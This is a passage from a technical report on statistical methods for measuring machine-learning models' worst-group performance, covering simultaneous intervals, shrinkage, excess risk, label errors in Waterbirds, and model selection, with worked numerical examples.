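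Confidence intervals also have to allow for the number of groups. Among 100 separate 95% intervals, about five will miss the true value, and the lowest-scoring group's interval is likely to be one of them. If all 100 groups have a true accuracy of 80% and 100 cases each, the minimum will be about 70%, with an ordinary interval of 61% to 79%, which wrongly excludes the true value. A simultaneous method widens the intervals so that all of them are correct together 95% of the time. The simplest is the Bonferroni correction, which here uses 99.95% intervals and gives 54% to 86%. When all the intervals are correct, the true minimum lies between the lowest of the lower limits and the lowest of the upper limits, whichever group it belongs to.

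The Bonferroni correction makes intervals wider, and wider than necessary when groups overlap, because the scores of overlapping groups rise and fall together. *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* (2023) accounts for this by bootstrapping the largest error across a collection of groups. The ordinary bootstrap fails here, so the method bootstraps a modified version of the error.

### Borrowing strength from other groups

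If a model is 90% accurate for women over 80 and for Hispanic patients generally, it is probably not 50% accurate for Hispanic women over 80, even if it got three out of six of them wrong. Many estimators use such information by pulling each group's score towards the others. In the simplest version, called empirical Bayes,

estimate = m + τ²/(τ² + σ²) · (observed score − m)

Here m is the typical score of the groups, τ is the standard deviation of their true scores and σ is the standard error of this group's score. Suppose m is 80%, τ is 5 points and a group scores 60%. If the group has 25 cases, σ is about 8 points and the estimate is 74%. If it has 400 cases, σ is about 2 points and the estimate is 63%.

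In *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups*, Herlihy, Truong and colleagues (2024) tested a more flexible version on a model that predicts whether diabetes patients will return to hospital within 30 days. They divided patients by race, sex and age into 32 groups. A test set of 5,000 patients had only six Hispanic women over 80, and nearly half the groups had fewer than 25 members. Their method predicts each group's score from its age band, race and sex, some medical averages, and a separate term for the group itself. They shrink these terms with a penalty and choose its strength by cross-validation. The method returns the raw scores if there is no penalty and gives every group the same score if the penalty is very strong.

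Herlihy and colleagues treated 73,988 hospital admissions as the whole population, so they knew the true scores, and drew 20 test sets from it. Their estimates were much closer to the true scores than the raw scores were, especially for groups of 25 or fewer. Their confidence intervals were up to 20% narrower than the standard ones and still included the true score about as often as they should. Empirical Bayes was about as accurate, but Herlihy and colleagues know of no standard way to put intervals around its estimates.

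They also tested the method from *Model-based metrics* (2021), which fits a statistical model to the scores that a predictive model gives patients in each group, then calculates accuracy or any other measure from the fitted model. Its intervals were the narrowest but missed the true value too often. *SureMap* (2024) describes a related estimator that can also use test results from other tasks, and reports that even one additional task made the estimates more accurate. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), from the US standards agency NIST, takes the same general approach and recommends explicit statistical models for benchmark results of large language models.

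Borrowing is a serious problem for worst-case evaluation because it harms the estimates for unusual groups most. If the true accuracy of the group with 25 cases is 60%, the estimate will be about 74% on average, and the evaluator will miss most of the failure. Papers in other fields describe the same trade-off. *Using shrinkage methods to estimate treatment effects in overlapping subgroups* (2024), on clinical trials, says that more bias is expected for subgroups that differ from the population. *Small Area Bayesian Dynamic Borrowing* (2026), on school tests, reports larger errors in very small groups when the source of the borrowed data differs from the group. These estimators reduce the average error over all groups, which is a different goal from finding the one that stands out. An evaluator who uses them should also publish the raw scores, and collect more cases from any group whose raw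 score is much lower than its estimate.

### Synthetic test cases

An evaluator can also generate artificial test cases for a small group. In *Can You Rely on Your Model Evaluation?*, van Breugel, Seedat and colleagues (2023) train a generative model on the real test set, use it to produce many new cases from the group, and score the predictive model on those. They report that this estimates performance on small groups more accurately than using real test data alone.

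This is another way of borrowing strength. The generator has only a few real cases from the group, so it fills in the rest from patterns in the whole dataset. Generating more cases removes the sampling error but not the errors in the generator. To measure those, van Breugel and colleagues train several generators independently and use the spread of the resulting scores as the measure of uncertainty. The spread doesn't capture errors that all the generators share, such as omitting a feature of the group that is absent from the few real cases.

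A small difference in accuracy can also be a large relative difference in error rate. In *Demographically-Conditioned Synthetic Medical Images for Bias Mitigation and Bias Detection* (2026), a classifier was 99.6% accurate on 16,761 real images and 98.7% accurate on the same number of synthetic ones. Its error rate was therefore about three times as high on the synthetic images, at 1.3% compared with 0.4%.

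*Enabling Granular Subgroup Level Model Evaluations by Generating Synthetic Medical Time Series* (2025) shows how to check whether synthetic cases help estimate a model's score on a group. It computes a reference score from most of the group's real test cases, then compares it with two estimates, one from the remaining fifth of the real cases and one from a large synthetic set. This check is only possible for groups with many real cases, which need synthetic data least.

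### Smoothed minima

Top-M accuracy is one of several scores that put most weight on the weak groups without depending on just one of them. Marchenko and Somov tested two others, the mean over the worst quarter of the groups and a "softmin", which averages all the groups with more weight on the lower-scoring ones. They split each test set in half many times, looked for differences between prompts in one half, and checked how many also appeared in the other.

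| Score | CivilComments | MultiNLI | Multilingual toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 60% | 82% | 87% |
| Mean of worst quarter | 69% | 93% | same as minimum |
| Softmin | 87–89% | 97% | 92–94% |
| Mean of all groups | 89% | 97% | 95% |

The softmin was more reliable on CivilComments because it had nearly stopped measuring the worst group. It ranked the prompts almost exactly as the plain mean did, with a rank correlation of at least 0.96. With Marchenko and Somov's settings, a group that scores 5 points below another gets only about 1.6 times its weight, so groups a few points apart count almost equally. They conclude that smoothing does not solve the problem. The mean of the worst quarter did better on MultiNLI, where it was reliable and still agreed closely with the minimum, but the prompts on that dataset tended to move the scores for all genres in the same direction.

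### What to report

Marchenko and Somov list seven checks for a claimed gain in worst-group accuracy. Six of them need only the predictions that the developer already has, and the seventh, running the prompts on a second model, cost them less than $2.50 per benchmark. Together with the methods above, they suggest that a sound report contains the following:

1. The definition of the groups, the number of cases in each, and the measure used within them. On CivilComments, one prompt raised accuracy on harmless comments mentioning Black people by 22 points, and lowered it on toxic ones from 82% to 61%. A minimum over separate cells for each identity and label could reward this, although balanced accuracy for that identity hardly changed.
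2. The score of every group with simultaneous intervals, and a note of any group too small to test. If the evaluator used shrinkage or synthetic cases, the raw scores should appear as well.
3. How often the lowest group stays the lowest when the cases are resampled. If it often changes, the evaluator should give the level of the minimum without drawing conclusions about the group.
4. For a claimed improvement, the number of versions tried, the best gain expected by chance from that many, and the change in the whole-test score. The gain of the initially worst group belongs next to the gain in the minimum.
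5. The same comparison on random groups of the same size, which shows how much precision the division into groups has cost.
6. Results on a second model, if the developer claims that a prompt or method works in general.

For model B in the earlier example, the report would give a lowest accuracy of 85%, from 100 cases in group 3. Simultaneous intervals for the three groups put the true minimum between about 75% and 92%, and group 3 would stay the lowest in about 97% of resamples. Model A's minimum of 60% has an interval of about 48% to 71%. The two intervals do not overlap, so sampling error is unlikely to explain B's higher worst-group accuracy.

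## Does a low group score show a fault in the model?

In the earlier example, model B gets 15% of the cases in group 3 wrong. Even if a larger test confirmed that figure, it would not show that B is a poor model for the group, because the errors may come from problems that a better model would not fix. The cases may be hard for any model, or the group may have an unusual base rate (the share of cases with a positive label). Some of the group's labels may be wrong, or the people who collected the data may have missed part of the group.

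### Excess risk

Excess risk is a model's risk on a group minus the lowest risk achievable there:

excess risk = R_g(f) − R*_g, where R*_g = inf over h in F of R_g(h)

Suppose a model that predicts complications after surgery is wrong for 12% of patients with planned operations and 26% of emergency patients, and the lowest error rates that any model available to the developer could achieve for these groups are 5% and 25%. Emergency patients have the higher risk, but patients with planned operations have the higher excess risk, which is the gap between the model's error rate and the lowest achievable one. The gap is 7 points for planned operations and 1 point for emergencies. A better model could therefore avoid 70 of the 120 errors made per 1,000 patients with planned operations, but only 10 of the 260 made per 1,000 emergency patients.

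The lowest achievable risk, or floor, depends on what the records contain as well as on the patients. Konti, Tschand and colleagues (2026) prove in *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness* that if two groups come from the same population and one has had extra medical tests, that group's floor is no higher than the other's, because a model can always ignore the extra results. The emergency patients might have a floor of 25% only because surgeons operate before the laboratory results arrive. The developer could not remove that error by changing the model, but the hospital might by ordering faster tests.

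### Base rates

Some metrics change with the base rate even if the model is equally good at recognising sick and healthy people in every group. Precision is the share of positive predictions that are correct. If a test detects a share s of sick people (its sensitivity) and clears a share c of healthy people (its specificity), and a share π of the group is sick, then

precision = s·π / (s·π + (1 − c)·(1 − π))

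A test with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity in two groups is 90% accurate in both, but its precision is 50% if 10% of the group is sick and 79% if 30% is.

Accuracy can also depend on the base rate. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Harris and colleagues, 2025) uses Californian census records in which 20.0% of Hispanic people and 50.4% of white people earn more than $50,000. A rule that predicts a lower income for everybody would be 80% accurate for Hispanic people and just under 50% accurate for white people, although it uses no information about anyone.

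### When should a good model score equally in every group?

Pfohl and colleagues answer this question with causal graphs, which are diagrams with arrows from causes to effects. Their graphs connect a case's features X, its yes-or-no outcome Y and its group A. In these graphs, some unrecorded factor that is more common in one group, such as poor living conditions, affects the features or the outcome, but group membership itself is not a cause.

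In some causal graphs, the features cause the outcome, as smoking causes lung disease. The groups may then differ in their features (covariate shift) or in how often the same features lead to the outcome (outcome shift). In other graphs, the outcome causes the features, as a disease causes symptoms. The groups may then differ in how common the disease is (label shift) or in the symptoms it produces (presentation shift).

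For each graph, Pfohl and colleagues consider the best possible model, which gives every case its true probability of a positive outcome given the model's inputs. They ask whether this model must satisfy two kinds of equality between groups, sufficiency and separation. Sufficiency means that cases with the same score have the same rate of positive outcomes in every group. Separation means that cases with the same outcome have the same distribution of scores in every group, so at any threshold all groups have the same sensitivity and the same specificity. In the table, "no" means that the graph does not guarantee the equality.

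| How the groups differ | Sufficiency | Separation |
|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | Yes | No |
| Outcome shift | Only if the model uses the group as an input | No |
| Label shift | Only if the model uses the group as an input | Only if it does not |
| Presentation shift | Only if the model uses the group as an input | No |

None of the graphs guarantees that the best possible model has the same average accuracy or average loss in every group. Suppose that patients' records sort them into a low-risk type, of whom 5% are ill, and a high-risk type, of whom 60% are ill. These rates are the same for younger and older patients, but the low-risk type makes up 80% of the younger patients and 20% of the older ones. This is covariate shift. The most accurate model predicts "healthy" for the low-risk type and "ill" for the high-risk type, with these results:

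| | Younger patients | Older patients |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate | 12% | 33% |
| Sensitivity | 75% | 98% |
| Specificity | 90% | 37% |
| Precision | 60% | 60% |

No model that uses these records can make fewer errors in either group, so the 21-point gap is not a fault in the model. A developer could close the gap only by adding information to the records or by worsening the predictions for younger patients.

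### Comparing groups on similar cases

Pfohl and colleagues recommend that evaluators add a controlled comparison to the usual table of group scores.

1. Choose a control variable V, which can be the features, the outcome or the model's score.
2. Train a second model to estimate P(A = a | V), the probability that a case with a given value of V belongs to group a.
3. Average the original model's performance over the whole population, weighting each case by that probability. This gives the population the same mix of V as the group.
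4. Subtract this weighted average from the group's actual performance. Call the difference T_a.

If there are as many younger patients as older ones, each type makes up half of the population, and the overall error rate is 22.5%, which is 10.5 points below the rate for older patients. The older group's weights are 0.2 for the low-risk type and 0.8 for the high-risk type, so its weighted error rate is 0.2 × 5% + 0.8 × 40% = 33%. This equals the older group's actual error rate, so T_a is zero and the mix of types accounts for the whole gap.

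Controlling for each variable tests a different assumption. If T_a is not zero after controlling for the features, and the model doesn't use the group as an input, outcome rates for the same features differ between groups. The developer can add the group, or a missing feature, to the model's inputs. Controlling for the score tests for sufficiency. If the model doesn't use the group, controlling for the outcome should remove the gap under label shift.

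A value of zero does not show that the model is good. If a model reversed both predictions in the example, its error rates would be 88% and 67%, but T_a would still be zero because its errors would depend only on a patient's type. Pfohl and colleagues acknowledge this limit. The comparison also shows little when the features reveal the group, because the weighted population then consists almost entirely of that group.

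Pfohl and colleagues applied the method to two tasks in the Californian census data. When predicting who has public health insurance, differences in features did not generally explain the gaps between racial and ethnic groups, and using the group as an input improved predictions for nearly all of them. When predicting income, differences in features explained more of the gaps, and using the group as an input helped less. But the income model gave inaccurate probabilities for a combined group of American Indian, Alaska Native, Native Hawaiian and Pacific Islander people, who made up less than 1% of the data. Adding race and ethnicity to the inputs did not solve this, but training a separate model for each group did. This looks like a real fault in the model, which the researchers think may come from the group's small share of the data.

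All these checks assume that the test data represent each group fairly. In one simulation, the data include 80% of the negative cases in both groups, but 50% of the positive cases in one group and 25% in the other. If the true base rate were 20% in both groups, the base rates in the data would be 13.5% and 7.2%. A model fitted to these data would underestimate the risk in both groups, and a test on data collected in the same way would not reveal the error. Selection into the data does less damage when it depends only on the features and the group, because the best model that uses both still gives correct probabilities. If selection depends only on the outcome, the probabilities are wrong, but the error is the same in every group for cases with the same score.

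### Splitting a fall in performance

A model's performance can fall in a new place because the mix of cases has changed or because the same features now lead to different outcomes. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, separate the two with a method from Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky. Let p and q be the distributions of features in the old and new places. The method compares the places on a shared distribution with density

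s(x) ∝ p(x)·q(x) / (p(x) + q(x))

which is high only for kinds of case that are common in both. If r_P(x) and r_Q(x) are the model's conditional risks in the two places, the change in risk is

(E_S[r_P] − E_P[r_P]) + (E_S[r_Q] − E_S[r_P]) + (E_Q[r_Q] − E_S[r_Q])

The middle term changes the relation between features and outcomes while holding the mix fixed. The other two change only the mix.

Suppose a clinic has 80% low-risk and 20% high-risk patients, and a model's error rates for the two types are 5% and 40%. A second clinic has the opposite mix, with error rates of 10% and 45%. The model's overall error rate is 12% at the first clinic and 38% at the second. On a shared distribution of half low-risk and half high-risk patients, it would be 22.5% with the first clinic's rates and 27.5% with the second's. The changed relation between features and outcomes therefore accounts for 5 points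 of the 26-point rise, and the changed patient mix accounts for 21. When there are many features, evaluators cannot count patients by type, so they train a classifier to tell the two places apart and derive the weights from its probabilities.

Liu and colleagues applied this to census and traffic data. The last column gives the R² of a straight line relating accuracy in the old and new settings, across many versions of 22 methods.

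| Task | Change | Fall in accuracy | Share due to changed relation | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi trips | New York to Bogotá | 16.1 points | 100% | 0.51 |
| Income | California to Puerto Rico | 10.3 points | 89% | 0.19 |
| Moving home | Mississippi to Hawaii | 8.3 points | 82% | 0.37 |
| Public health insurance | Nebraska to Louisiana | 16.5 points | 62% | 0.38 |
| Traffic accidents | California to Oregon | 21.6 points | 60% | 0.04 |
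| Public health insurance | 2010 to 2017 | 6.4 points | 13% | 0.75 |
| Income | Mostly younger to mostly older people | 11.2 points | 0% | 0.84 |

They constructed the change in age themselves to get an example dominated by the mix, and they chose the other six to cover a range. They also looked more systematically at 169 pairs of places or times between which accuracy fell by more than 8 points. In 87% of these pairs, the changed relation accounted for more than half of the fall (their introduction gives 80%). The split might be different for smaller falls. Judging by the R² values, average accuracy is also a much poorer guide to performance elsewhere when the relation changes.

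Liu and colleagues think changed relations are common in tables because tables leave out relevant features. For example, living costs and the job market affect incomes in Puerto Rico, but census records do not include them. If the records did include them, some of the changed relation would count as a changed mix. The split therefore depends on which features are recorded, as the floor does. It is still useful for choosing a remedy. If the mix has changed, the developer can reweight the training data or collect more of the cases that have become common. If the relation has changed, the developer needs outcomes from the new place or the missing features.

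For demographic groups, they found much less evidence of a changed relation. In each of five standard datasets, they trained a model on the largest group by sex and race, such as white men, and tested it on the smallest, such as non-white women. They measured the model's relative regret, which is its error rate divided by the lowest achievable rate, minus one. In the surgery example, this is 140% for planned operations and 4% for emergencies. Relative regret was small in all five datasets, so a low score for the smallest group would mostly reflect the lowest error rate achievable for that group. But measures based on error rates can miss faults in the predicted probabilities, such as the one Pfohl and colleagues found in the income model.

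### Wrong labels in Waterbirds

Label errors lower a model's measured accuracy even when its predictions are correct. If 5% of the labels in a group are wrong, a perfect model scores 95% on that group. Label errors concentrated in a small group affect worst-group accuracy more than average accuracy.

Waterbirds, the benchmark with pasted backgrounds, has label errors. According to *Just Train Twice* (2021), birds on a list of names that includes gulls, terns and mallards are labelled as waterbirds, and all others are labelled as landbirds. Asgari Taghanaki, Khani and colleagues (2022) found in *MaskTune* that some landbirds were labelled as waterbirds. Jo and colleagues name three mislabelled species, the Western Wood-Pewee, the Eastern Towhee and the Western Meadowlark. All three names contain the letters "tern", so the error probably came from a text search for terns.

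Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues report that correcting the dataset raised the worst-group accuracy of standard training from 60% to 80.8%. This increase overstates the effect of the wrong labels, because the team also removed images whose background photograph already contained other birds, and took the 60% from Sagawa and colleagues instead of retraining on the original data. Jo and colleagues corrected only the labels and measured a smaller increase in worst-group accuracy with robust training, from 90.6% to 94.1%, so the group's error rate fell by more than a third.

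The wrong labels also reversed a comparison between two tests. Jo and colleagues made a harder version of Waterbirds in which the waterbirds on land were all waterfowl in training and all seabirds in testing. Robust training scored 91.7% on this version, higher than on the original. The harder version did not contain the mislabelled birds in that group. With correct labels in the original, the harder version had the lower score, as expected.

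Subtracting a floor does not reliably correct for wrong labels. If labels are wrong at random, no model can predict the errors, so they raise the floor and the subtraction removes much of their effect. But the label errors in Waterbirds depend on species, so a model can learn them. A model that classifies every Eastern Towhee as a waterbird then scores better than one that classifies the species correctly, and the correct model appears to have excess risk.

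Group labels can also be wrong. *Take One Gram of Neural Features, Get Enhanced Group Robustness* (2022) shows Waterbirds images with sand or heavy vegetation that are labeled as having water backgrounds. Its method, which infers the groups from the images, did better on this dataset than robust training with the official groups. A model that relies on the background could get such an image right or wrong for reasons unrelated to the image's assigned group.

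### Minimax excess risk

Agarwal and Zhang (2022), in *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift*, propose choosing the model with the lowest worst-case excess risk:

min over f of max over g of (R_g(f) − R*_g)

This is the minimax regret rule that Manski prefers, with groups or test distributions as the states of nature. The main argument for it is that a single group with a very high error floor can otherwise determine the score. Mo, Tang and colleagues (2024) make this argument in *Minimax Regret Learning for Data with Heterogeneous Sub-populations*.

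Agarwal and Zhang illustrate this with a number-guessing task. In one setting the number is always 0.1, and in the other it is 0 or 1 with equal probability. Only two guesses are available, and the loss is the squared error.

| | Guess 0.3 | Guess 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk when the number is always 0.1 | 0.04 | 0.25 |
| Risk when the number is 0 or 1 | 0.29 | 0.26 |
| Worst-case risk | 0.29 | 0.26 |
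| Worst-case excess risk | 0.03 | 0.21 |

Worst-case risk is lower for 0.6 because it is slightly better in the noisy setting. Worst-case excess risk is lower for 0.3 because 0.6 is much worse in the other setting.

They also give an example where they consider worst-case risk the better guide. One model has risks of 0.5 and 0.9 in two settings, and another has risks of just over 0.5 and 0.4. The second model is nearly as good in the first setting and far better in the second. But a third model has risks of 0 and 1, which makes the floors 0 and 0.4. The largest excess is then 0.5 for the first model and slightly more for the second, so minimax excess risk selects the first. The floor of 0 comes from a model that nobody would use, because it fails completely in the second setting. A floor calculated separately for each group may therefore be too low for any acceptable model to reach.

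The greater practical difficulty is that nobody knows each group's floor, the best achievable loss for that group. Konti and colleagues estimate it by training models on that group alone. They hold out part of the group's data, use cross-validation on the rest to choose a type of model, then train it and score it on the held-out part. They repeat this for each part and average the results. Models trained on few patients often fall short of the floor, so the estimate can be too high for a small group, which hides some of its excess risk. To guard against this, they subtract a margin for sampling error.

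The margin can be as large as the excess loss they want to measure. For a Swiss hospital with 123 patients, it lowered the estimated floor from 0.237 to 0.027. In the same experiment, the highest excess losses of the methods they compared ranged from 0.178 to 0.219, so the margin alone could decide which hospital appears to have the worst model. They conclude that excess loss helps when floors differ and the estimates are reliable. The same problem arises in training. *Efficient Algorithms for Empirical Group Distributionally Robust Optimization and Beyond* (2024) adds a separate stage to estimate the floors, and *Efficient Stochastic Approximation of Minimax Excess Risk Optimization* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2023) shows how to limit the bias from errors in these estimates.

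An evaluator can often show that a model is at fault without knowing the floor, the lowest risk any model could achieve on the group. If another model has a lower risk on the group, and the developer could have used it, the first model's excess risk is at least the difference. For example, the three companies in *Gender Shades* released new versions that made far fewer errors on the same portraits of darker-skinned women, so much of the earlier error was avoidable with the methods of 2018. It is harder to show that a group's cases are hard for any model, because even when several models do equally badly, as on the warfarin patients whose doses were predicted worst, another model might do better.

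### The harm to the group

An objection to excess risk is that a poor prediction harms a patient in the same way whatever its cause. In the surgery example, the model is wrong for 26 of every 100 emergency patients, and they are no safer for the fact that no model could get below 25. The hospital should therefore use raw risk to decide whether to use the model for these patients and how much surgeons should rely on it. It also has to compare the model with doctors working without it, who may do better or worse. Pfohl and colleagues point out that even an accurate model can do harm, because the effect on patients depends on what the hospital does with the predictions.

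Excess risk is more useful than raw risk for deciding where to improve the model and whether its developer is to blame. Further work on the model could remove seven points of error for planned operations but at most one for emergency patients. A high error floor is a reason to spend money on better tests, more complete records or correct labels instead. A regulator that penalised developers for raw risk alone would give them a reason to avoid hard groups.

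A low excess risk shows only that the model does about as well as the available data allow. If a hospital orders fewer tests for poorer patients, the lowest error rate achievable with their data may be higher, and a model that reaches it has no excess risk. These patients still have grounds to complain about the hospital, and the problem shows up in their raw error rate.

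## Does choosing models by their worst group give better models?

Developers usually have several models to choose from. Each training run produces checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at different stages, and developers repeat the run with other settings and training methods. They then score each model on validation data, which are labelled cases kept apart from both the training data and the final test data. The score used to choose a model can be average accuracy, worst-group accuracy or another measure, regardless of which loss the training minimised.

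The selection procedure can matter more than the training method. *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (2026) cites a 2021 finding by Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz that well-tuned standard training matched most methods designed for new environments when models were selected the same way for every method. Methods meant to improve results for the groups where a model performs worst often depend on group labels for model selection. *ProME*, for example, trains without group labels but uses them in the validation data to pick the final model.

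### Selection without group labels

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, tested how much depends on those labels. They trained over 10,000 models with 20 methods on 12 datasets of images, text and medical records, mostly using ResNet-50 and BERT. Their datasets cover four types of shift. One is spurious correlation, and the others are:

- Attribute imbalance: some attributes are much rarer than others in training.
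- Class imbalance: some labels are much rarer than others in training.
- Attribute generalisation: some test cases have an attribute, such as a new background, that never appears in training.

To compare selection scores, they picked the checkpoint in each run with the best value of each score on the validation data. They measured how far its worst-group test accuracy fell short of an oracle's. The oracle picks the checkpoint with the best worst-group accuracy on the test data, which a developer could not do in practice.

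| Score used to choose the checkpoint | Points lost, six main datasets | Points lost, all 12 datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-class accuracy | 1.8 | 2.4 |
| Balanced accuracy | 2.7 | 3.4 |
| Smallest gap between classes | 2.7 | 5.5 |
| Overall AUROC | 8.4 | 6.7 |
| Overall accuracy | 15.0 | 10.2 |

Worst-class accuracy is the lowest accuracy on any class, so computing it requires no group labels. Adding group labels to the validation data improved worst-group accuracy by less than two points on average. Part of every loss in the table is unavoidable, because the oracle benefits from chance differences in the test data.

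Most of the advantage of worst-class accuracy comes from datasets with a rare label. In the six datasets with the most unequal labels, it beat overall accuracy by 13.7 points on average, compared with 1.9 points in the other six. In CheXpert, a set of chest X-rays, one label covers about 90% of cases, so a checkpoint that always predicts it scores about 90% overall and 0% on the other label. Choosing by overall accuracy lost 30.9 points there, and choosing by worst-class accuracy lost 0.4.

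Worst-class accuracy can still miss a failure inside a class. Blond men make up about 6% of the blond people in CelebA, so a model could get all of them wrong and still score about 94% on the blond class. Choosing models by other scores that ignore groups can give much worse results. *Fisher-Glass Learning* (2026) reports an experiment in which choosing a setting by validation loss gained 2.1 points of average accuracy over a matched control but lost 12.6 points of worst-group accuracy. The size of the worst-group loss is uncertain because there were only five runs (the 95% interval is 3.7 to 21.6 points).

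Good selection cannot help if none of the candidate models handles the shift. Yang and colleagues found that the methods they tested consistently improved on standard training for spurious correlations and class imbalance, but gave little gain for attribute imbalance and none for unseen attributes. The best method on average, deep feature reweighting (DFR), trains a network normally and then retrains its last layer on balanced data. Without group labels, it balanced the classes instead, and raised worst-group accuracy from 69.1% to 89.0% on Waterbirds and from 41.7% to 75.8% on CheXpert. On two of the three datasets with unseen attributes it did slightly worse than standard training, and on the third its gain was within the noise. Retraining the last layer changes how much weight the model gives to features it already computes, but it cannot supply examples of an attribute missing from the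 training data.

The choice of starting network can matter as much as the choice of method. With standard training on Waterbirds, the worst-group accuracy of one type of network was 51.2% after pretraining on 1.2 million images, 69.9% after 14 million and 82.7% after 3.6 billion. On CheXpert, worst-group accuracy rose only from 40.4% to 48.7%, perhaps because a network learns little about X-rays from everyday photographs.

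### Lower precision and lower averages

Yang and colleagues also found that models with higher worst-group accuracy tended to have lower worst-case precision, which is the lowest precision for any class. Moving a decision threshold alone can produce this pattern. Suppose a model scores 10,000 faces for blond hair and predicts "blond" above some threshold. The faces belong to 1,400 blond women, 100 blond men and 8,500 dark-haired people, and false alarms are equally common among dark-haired men and women.

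| | High threshold | Low threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Blond women found | 1,260 (90%) | 1,330 (95%) |
| Blond men found | 50 (50%) | 85 (85%) |
| Dark-haired people called blond | 255 (3%) | 850 (10%) |
| Worst-group accuracy | 50% | 85% |
| Precision for "blond" | 84% | 62% |
| Average accuracy | 95.6% | 90.7% |

With the lower threshold, the model finds 35 more blond men and 70 more blond women, but also wrongly labels 595 more people as blond. Lowering the threshold does not make the model better at telling blond hair from dark.

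Something similar may have happened on CelebA. With group labels available, DFR raised worst-group accuracy from 62.6% under standard training to 90.4%, but it lowered worst-case precision from 76.4% to 63.2% and average accuracy from 95.1% to 91.9%. AUROC, which does not depend on a threshold, also fell slightly, from 98.4% to 97.9%. This suggests that much of the gain came from classifying more people as blond, although overall AUROC can fall even if a model gets better at ranking a small group such as blond men.

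Yang and colleagues call the trade-off fundamental, but it does not appear in their Waterbirds results. DFR raised worst-group accuracy from 69.1% to 91.0%, worst-case precision from 60.7% to 77.5% and AUROC from 91.0% to 97.4%, so the retrained model was better at separating the two kinds of bird. Before crediting a robust method with a gain, a developer should check whether the original model would match it with a different threshold.

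### When the minimum is too noisy to choose by

Choosing a model by its worst group takes more validation data than choosing by its average. Zhang, Hsu and Balakrishnan (2026), in *Shaky Prepend*, simulated a task in which reducing the total loss conflicted with reducing the worst group's loss. With 26,000 training points per run, tuning for the worst group lowered that group's loss. With 260 points, tuning for the worst group became unreliable, and it gave one method a higher worst-group loss than tuning for the total loss did. They recommend tuning for the total loss when data are scarce, even if the goal is to lower the worst group's loss.

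Mussard and colleagues found a similar reversal with their redrawn photographs of textures. With 64 groups, choosing settings by plain accuracy gave slightly higher worst-group test accuracy than choosing them by worst-group accuracy. They point out that when nearly every setting scores close to zero on some group, worst-group accuracy barely distinguishes one setting from another.

### A comparison on clinical records

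Benchmarks such as Waterbirds contain a strong shortcut that robust training can teach a model not to rely on. In *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance*, Pfohl, Zhang and colleagues (2021) tested whether such training also improves worst-group performance on hospital records, which have no deliberately added shortcut. Three of their five tasks used the records of 212,140 Stanford patients to predict death in hospital, a stay of a week or more, and readmission within 30 days. The other two used two public databases to predict deaths in intensive care. They defined the groups by age, sex, or race and ethnicity.

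The baseline was standard training on all patients together, with settings chosen by average loss. The alternatives were a separate model for each group, equal sampling of groups, selection by the worst group's loss or AUROC, and five versions of robust training. The alternatives rarely beat the baseline overall, in the worst case or for any single group. In models predicting deaths at Stanford, selection by the worst group's AUROC raised the overall AUROC by about 0.007 but not the worst group's AUROC. It also made the predicted probabilities less accurate overall.

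One difficulty was deciding which group was worst. Cross-entropy loss tends to be higher where deaths are more common, even for a model that uses no information about individual patients. Of the Stanford patients aged 75 to 89, 4.1% died, and predicting that rate for everyone in the group gives an average loss of 0.170. Of those aged 30 to 44, 0.6% died, and the same rule gives 0.037. A method that targets the highest loss will therefore tend to concentrate on the oldest patients. When patients were grouped by age, robust training did worse than the baseline, particularly for younger patients. The version that first subtracts the part of the loss due to the death rate did the least damage.

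These results are good evidence that robust methods don't automatically help, but they don't rule out that such methods sometimes do. The datasets were large, with 8,189 patients in even the smallest racial group at Stanford. Some estimates were too imprecise to reveal moderate gains. Pfohl and colleagues conclude that improving predictions for a group may require more patients from it or more informative records.

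### Prediction sets and tabular models in 2026

Conformal prediction returns a set of possible answers instead of one. A developer uses labelled cases to set a threshold so that the set contains the right answer at a chosen rate, such as 90%. The share of sets that contain the right answer is called coverage. *Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage* compares five training methods on Waterbirds and CelebA, using "calibration" to mean setting these thresholds. With one threshold for all groups, an ordinary model had 89% coverage across all Waterbirds images but only 51% for waterbirds on land. Setting a separate threshold for each group raised coverage for waterbirds on land to 85% without retraining.

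A shared threshold can fail a small group badly because the target applies only to the average. If the group has share π and coverage c_w, and the other cases have coverage c_o, a 90% target requires π·c_w + (1 − π)·c_o = 0.9, so

0.9 − c_w = (1 − π)·(c_o − c_w)

When π is 2.5%, the group's coverage can be 51% if coverage elsewhere is just 91%.

Worst-group coverage differed between training methods by up to 36 percentage points with a shared threshold, but by at most 2.4 with separate ones. This result counts against robust training less than the paper's title suggests, because separate thresholds fix each group's coverage almost by construction, as the paper acknowledges. They can do so by enlarging the sets, and a set that contains both "waterbird" and "landbird" is always right but gives the user no information. With separate thresholds, the ordinary model's sets for its worst group grew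 from 1.08 labels to 1.28 on average, while the best robust method needed only 1.16, so robust training can still make the answers more informative. The study also gives some support to selection by worst-group accuracy. In seven of eight combinations of network and dataset, the method with the highest worst-group accuracy did not fall significantly further short of the coverage target than the best method, even with a shared threshold. Both datasets have only two possible answers, so the results might differ for tasks with many.

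Robust training also produced large gains in 2026. Tabular foundation models such as TabPFN take a table of labelled rows as input and predict the label of a new row without retraining. *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* adjusts 0.016% of TabPFN's parameters by robust training on clusters of similar rows, which stand in for unknown groups. Averaged over five benchmarks, worst-group accuracy rose from 47.9% to 72.6%, and mean accuracy with groups weighted equally rose from 73.8% to 79.3%. Ordinary fine-tuning left both almost unchanged.

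On census data from Massachusetts, however, the same method lowered worst-group accuracy from 77.0% to 70.9% and the group mean from 83.0% to 80.0%. TabPFN was already fairly accurate on its weakest groups there, so robust training had less to improve. A developer should therefore keep the original model as a candidate and compare it with the robustly trained one on labelled groups.

### The case for the worst group

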